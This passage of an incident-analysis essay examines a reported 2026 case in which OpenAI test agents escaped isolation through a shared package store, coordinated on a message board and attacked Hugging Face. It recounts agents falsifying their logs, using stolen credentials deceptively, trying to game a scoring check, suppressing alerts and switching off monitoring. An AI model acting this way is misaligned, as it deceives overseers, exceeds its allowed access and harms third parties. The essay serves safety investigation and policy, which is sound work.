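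OpenAI had all the records, but it was investigating itself. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings and let three researchers investigate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The researchers' joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

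The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that, apart from omissions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

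The researchers' findings changed a great deal over their repeat visits. By the end of the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts of agents at work. They and OpenAI traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that these transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a set that covered a little over 90 per cent. The researchers learned only at this point that some agents had falsified the recorded output of their own commands. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such entries.

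The falsified entries were small experiments and easy to spot, but they mean that investigators can't treat an agent's log like the chart recorder at NIST, which could not alter its own trace. Investigators need at least one record that the agent cannot reach, and a way to compare it with the agent's log.

Wijk and colleagues had more material than three people could read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Its summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they described. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that the model lied to them but are not confident they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been a better second reader, but still not an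 independent one.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, models trained to be very persistent, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their own tasks.

The evidence about the tasks is strong. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 22 per cent accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and they work longest on tasks they can't finish, so the effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of time. OpenAI reports no run in which it removed only the impossible tasks, which would have tested this directly.

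It also reviewed how the research model had been trained. In several exercises the model had been rewarded after getting round a restriction, for example by copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. Probing of forbidden systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents both became more frequent during one of the training runs. This is the closest thing in the published record to a root cause in the model itself. An Anthropic test described in Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* gives it some support. In that test, a model that had repeatedly been rewarded for shortcuts became more willing to break rules in new situations.

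The investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI and Hugging Face both say the agents were searching for the answers, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours. But according to their written reasoning, they expected a second check on whether they had used the specified weakness, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

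The difference affects which fix would work. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them from cheating. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors, whose work Financiarul also describes, noticed that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted it couldn't do the task or was caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by trying to cheat. Penalizing cheating might help, but it could also teach agents to hide it. Removing the impossible tasks, or giving credit for reporting them, seems safer.

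### Which barriers failed

The following barrier analysis is an illustration based on the two August reports, not an official finding.

| Barrier | Performance | OpenAI's correction |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Failed, because the shared package store offered a way out | Separate network controls around each test and around the whole cluster |
| No contact between agents | Failed, because all of them used the same store | Removal of the store from this environment |
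| Alert of 27 June | Worked, but the test continued | A rule to pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false |
| Repair of 5–6 July | Blocked one weakness; agents found another within two days | Regular automated attacks on its own systems |
| Safeguards used for customers | Absent by choice | Automatic monitoring of reasoning and actions during tests and training |
| Hugging Face's own defences | Failed at first, then ended the intrusion | Not for OpenAI to correct |

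The first two barriers had a common-cause failure. One service was meant to remove the agents' need for internet access and was also the one point where they all connected, so when it proved vulnerable, both forms of isolation failed. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security aim, which is the right lesson if it tests that the controls are independent instead of assuming so.

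Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a monitor that the agents can access can fail together with the barrier it watches. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which may well be true. But staff had already received an alert two weeks before the attack, traced it to the right test, and let the test run. An earlier alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, so the 30-minute rule is probably more useful than the new monitors.

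### Why people let the test continue

Wijk and colleagues document the agents' reasoning at length, including what the agents wrote when they found the message board, how they divided up the work, and how they came to join an attack they recognised as outside their task. At least one agent refused because it judged the operation malicious. An HPES investigator would want to compare that run with the others.

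OpenAI devotes one sentence to the people involved, writing that on 27 June the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". It doesn't explain why this seemed right to them, which is what HPES is designed to find out. They may have thought attacks by agents were normal in a cyber test, believed the isolation would hold, or lacked the authority to interrupt an expensive experiment. Each of these explanations calls for a different correction, and a 30-minute deadline addresses only some of them.

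OpenAI's classification of the problem may partly explain why the repair of 5 and 6 July fixed the package store but did not address the agents' behaviour. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later as a result of the models' own strategies. A security responder who finds a weakness in a package store will fix the store.

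Learning more would require interviewing the responders. The outside researchers could not do this because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and corrections.

### Management and accepted risks

The advisory firm behind IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in monitoring and governance in OpenAI's account, and thought that it left open which controls and governance the industry should adopt. A MORT chart makes the gaps more specific:

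| Management question | What OpenAI or the researchers have published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a test? | On-call staff gave advice; OpenAI now plans to clarify who decides | Who had the authority in June |
| Did warnings reach managers? | Responders saw the message board on 27 June, but on 5 July it was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible | How the information was lost in eight days |
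| Who approved the restart on 7 July? | OpenAI gave approval after repairing the store | The person, and the assessment behind the decision |
| Did managers knowingly accept the risk of testing without safeguards? | The controls "balanced security and utility" as OpenAI then understood the threat | Any analysis written before the event |

A strict MORT investigator would leave all four items blue because there is no published standard to judge them against. OpenAI already had an incident response plan, but it did not state in its report what the plan required staff to do on 27 June. The last row matters most. Running a dangerous test without safeguards can be a legitimate assumed risk, because safeguards would change what the test measures. But OpenAI seems to have accepted the risk of running a capable agent in an isolated environment, and by the time of the restart its own staff had evidence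 that the environment was not isolated.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing its processes. Its action plan is long, and the technical actions are mostly concrete. However, OpenAI names no one responsible for any of the actions and sets no completion dates, which was also true of its corrections after the over-agreeable version of GPT-4o.

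California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has proposed his own management cause. He sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed before safety, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has tested Bonta's claim, and "culture" explains as little here as "complacency" did in NIST's list. But his office can compel answers, which the three researchers could not, and it had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October.

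### Why the weakness was not found earlier

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In ASSET's terms, these are two surveillance deficiencies, and they need different corrections.

For the message board and the escape route, the failure was in restoration, meaning the correction of a known problem. One team saw both around 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI contained the agents. Responders saw the board again on 27 June, so more detection would not have changed much.

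OpenAI failed to detect the habits that the model picked up in training until after the attack, when it searched the written reasoning from millions of past runs. Until then, it had monitored such reasoning mainly where staff used models for coding, and much less in research runs. The missing check was therefore closer monitoring of research runs, which was realistic because OpenAI already had the technique.

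This history is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The contributing factors had been appearing since spring, although the particular combination in July may have been rare.

An event on 20 September gives some idea of how well the corrections worked. According to IBTimes UK's summary of its complaint, California alleges that an agent in a training run left its closed environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it ran for another two hours until people intervened. If this is accurate, detection had improved from weeks to minutes, but restoration was still slow. In August, OpenAI had written that it was still working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert.

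### The incidents as a group

ASSET investigators would look beyond a single event. Hugging Face was far from the only case, but outsiders can't tell how many there were. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made 27 of them public. That figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports and have not been separately confirmed. Fortune, as relayed by Financiarul, counts over 100 incidents across the major laboratories. These figures probably use different definitions.

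IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, kept by the security company Manifold. The operators fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent of them, and the exact model and version in only 12 per cent. Manifold sells protection against such incidents and decided for itself what counts as full disclosure, so the percentages are rough. Without the exact version, outside investigators cannot recreate the incident to test the stated cause.

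The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took 13 days to disclose if the event began on 8 July, when the agents got back online, but 70 days if it began with the first message on 12 May. A company that defines its incidents narrowly will appear to disclose them faster, and its investigations will leave out the early warnings.

A few conditions seem to recur. Wijk and colleagues heard from several OpenAI researchers that models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May, and they note reports of other companies' agents doing the same. To establish whether the incidents share a weakness, someone would need to classify the unpublished ones too, as with the earlier unlatchings at NIST.

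### What the law requires

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. Most laws on the subject apply only to severe harm or to products on the market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Whether the July attack qualifies is debatable. Bonta's two claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, both much older areas of law. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72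 hours.

European law comes closer to requiring an investigation. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to investigate a serious incident, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to include a root cause analysis when they report a serious incident. Neither specifies who should do the analysis or how independent they must be, and Article 73 would not cover a research model that was never used outside the laboratory.

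### Proposals for better investigations

Before its researchers went to OpenAI, METR had published how it thought such incidents should be investigated. According to The Decoder, the investigation would have two parts. The first establishes which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether they deceived anyone or would have done worse. The second is a root cause analysis, in which outsiders trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's corrections would remove the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower inquiry first to give the public the basic facts quickly.

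The narrow July investigation covered most of the first part and none of the second, which OpenAI did alone, so nobody independent has checked the claim about training or the plan of action. The research model is still in encrypted storage, so a longer inquiry remains possible, at least into the technical causes.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) concentrates on the evidence investigators need. It divides causes into those in the system, such as its training, those in the circumstances, such as a malicious instruction, and those in the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. It proposes that developers keep activity logs, documentation and details of the agent's tools so that investigators can tell these causes apart. Such records would have been well suited to investigating the agents at OpenAI, but they would not have explained the decision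 of 27 June, because the relevant evidence was what the staff knew and thought. METR's list also leaves out this kind of evidence. Both proposals would be stronger with a few questions from HPES and MORT about the people who saw the warnings.

Outsiders can also investigate without the developer's permission. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects traces that agents leave on the public internet. In October it described one case of agents trying to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs and another of unusual searches of newspaper archives. Investigators could name the models in the first case but neither the model nor its operator in the second, so they had no one to ask about causes.

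Some critics want a public body with legal powers, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. It could demand records, choose its own questions and publish without the company's approval. For now, the alternative is prosecutors. Besides the Californian lawsuit, Arizona has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the apparent infiltration of banks, according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). Prosecutors can compel disclosure, but an engineer who fears a trial has good reason to say as little as possible about why a test was allowed to continue. Aviation deals with this problem by separating the investigation of causes from decisions about liability, and Congress has barred the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.
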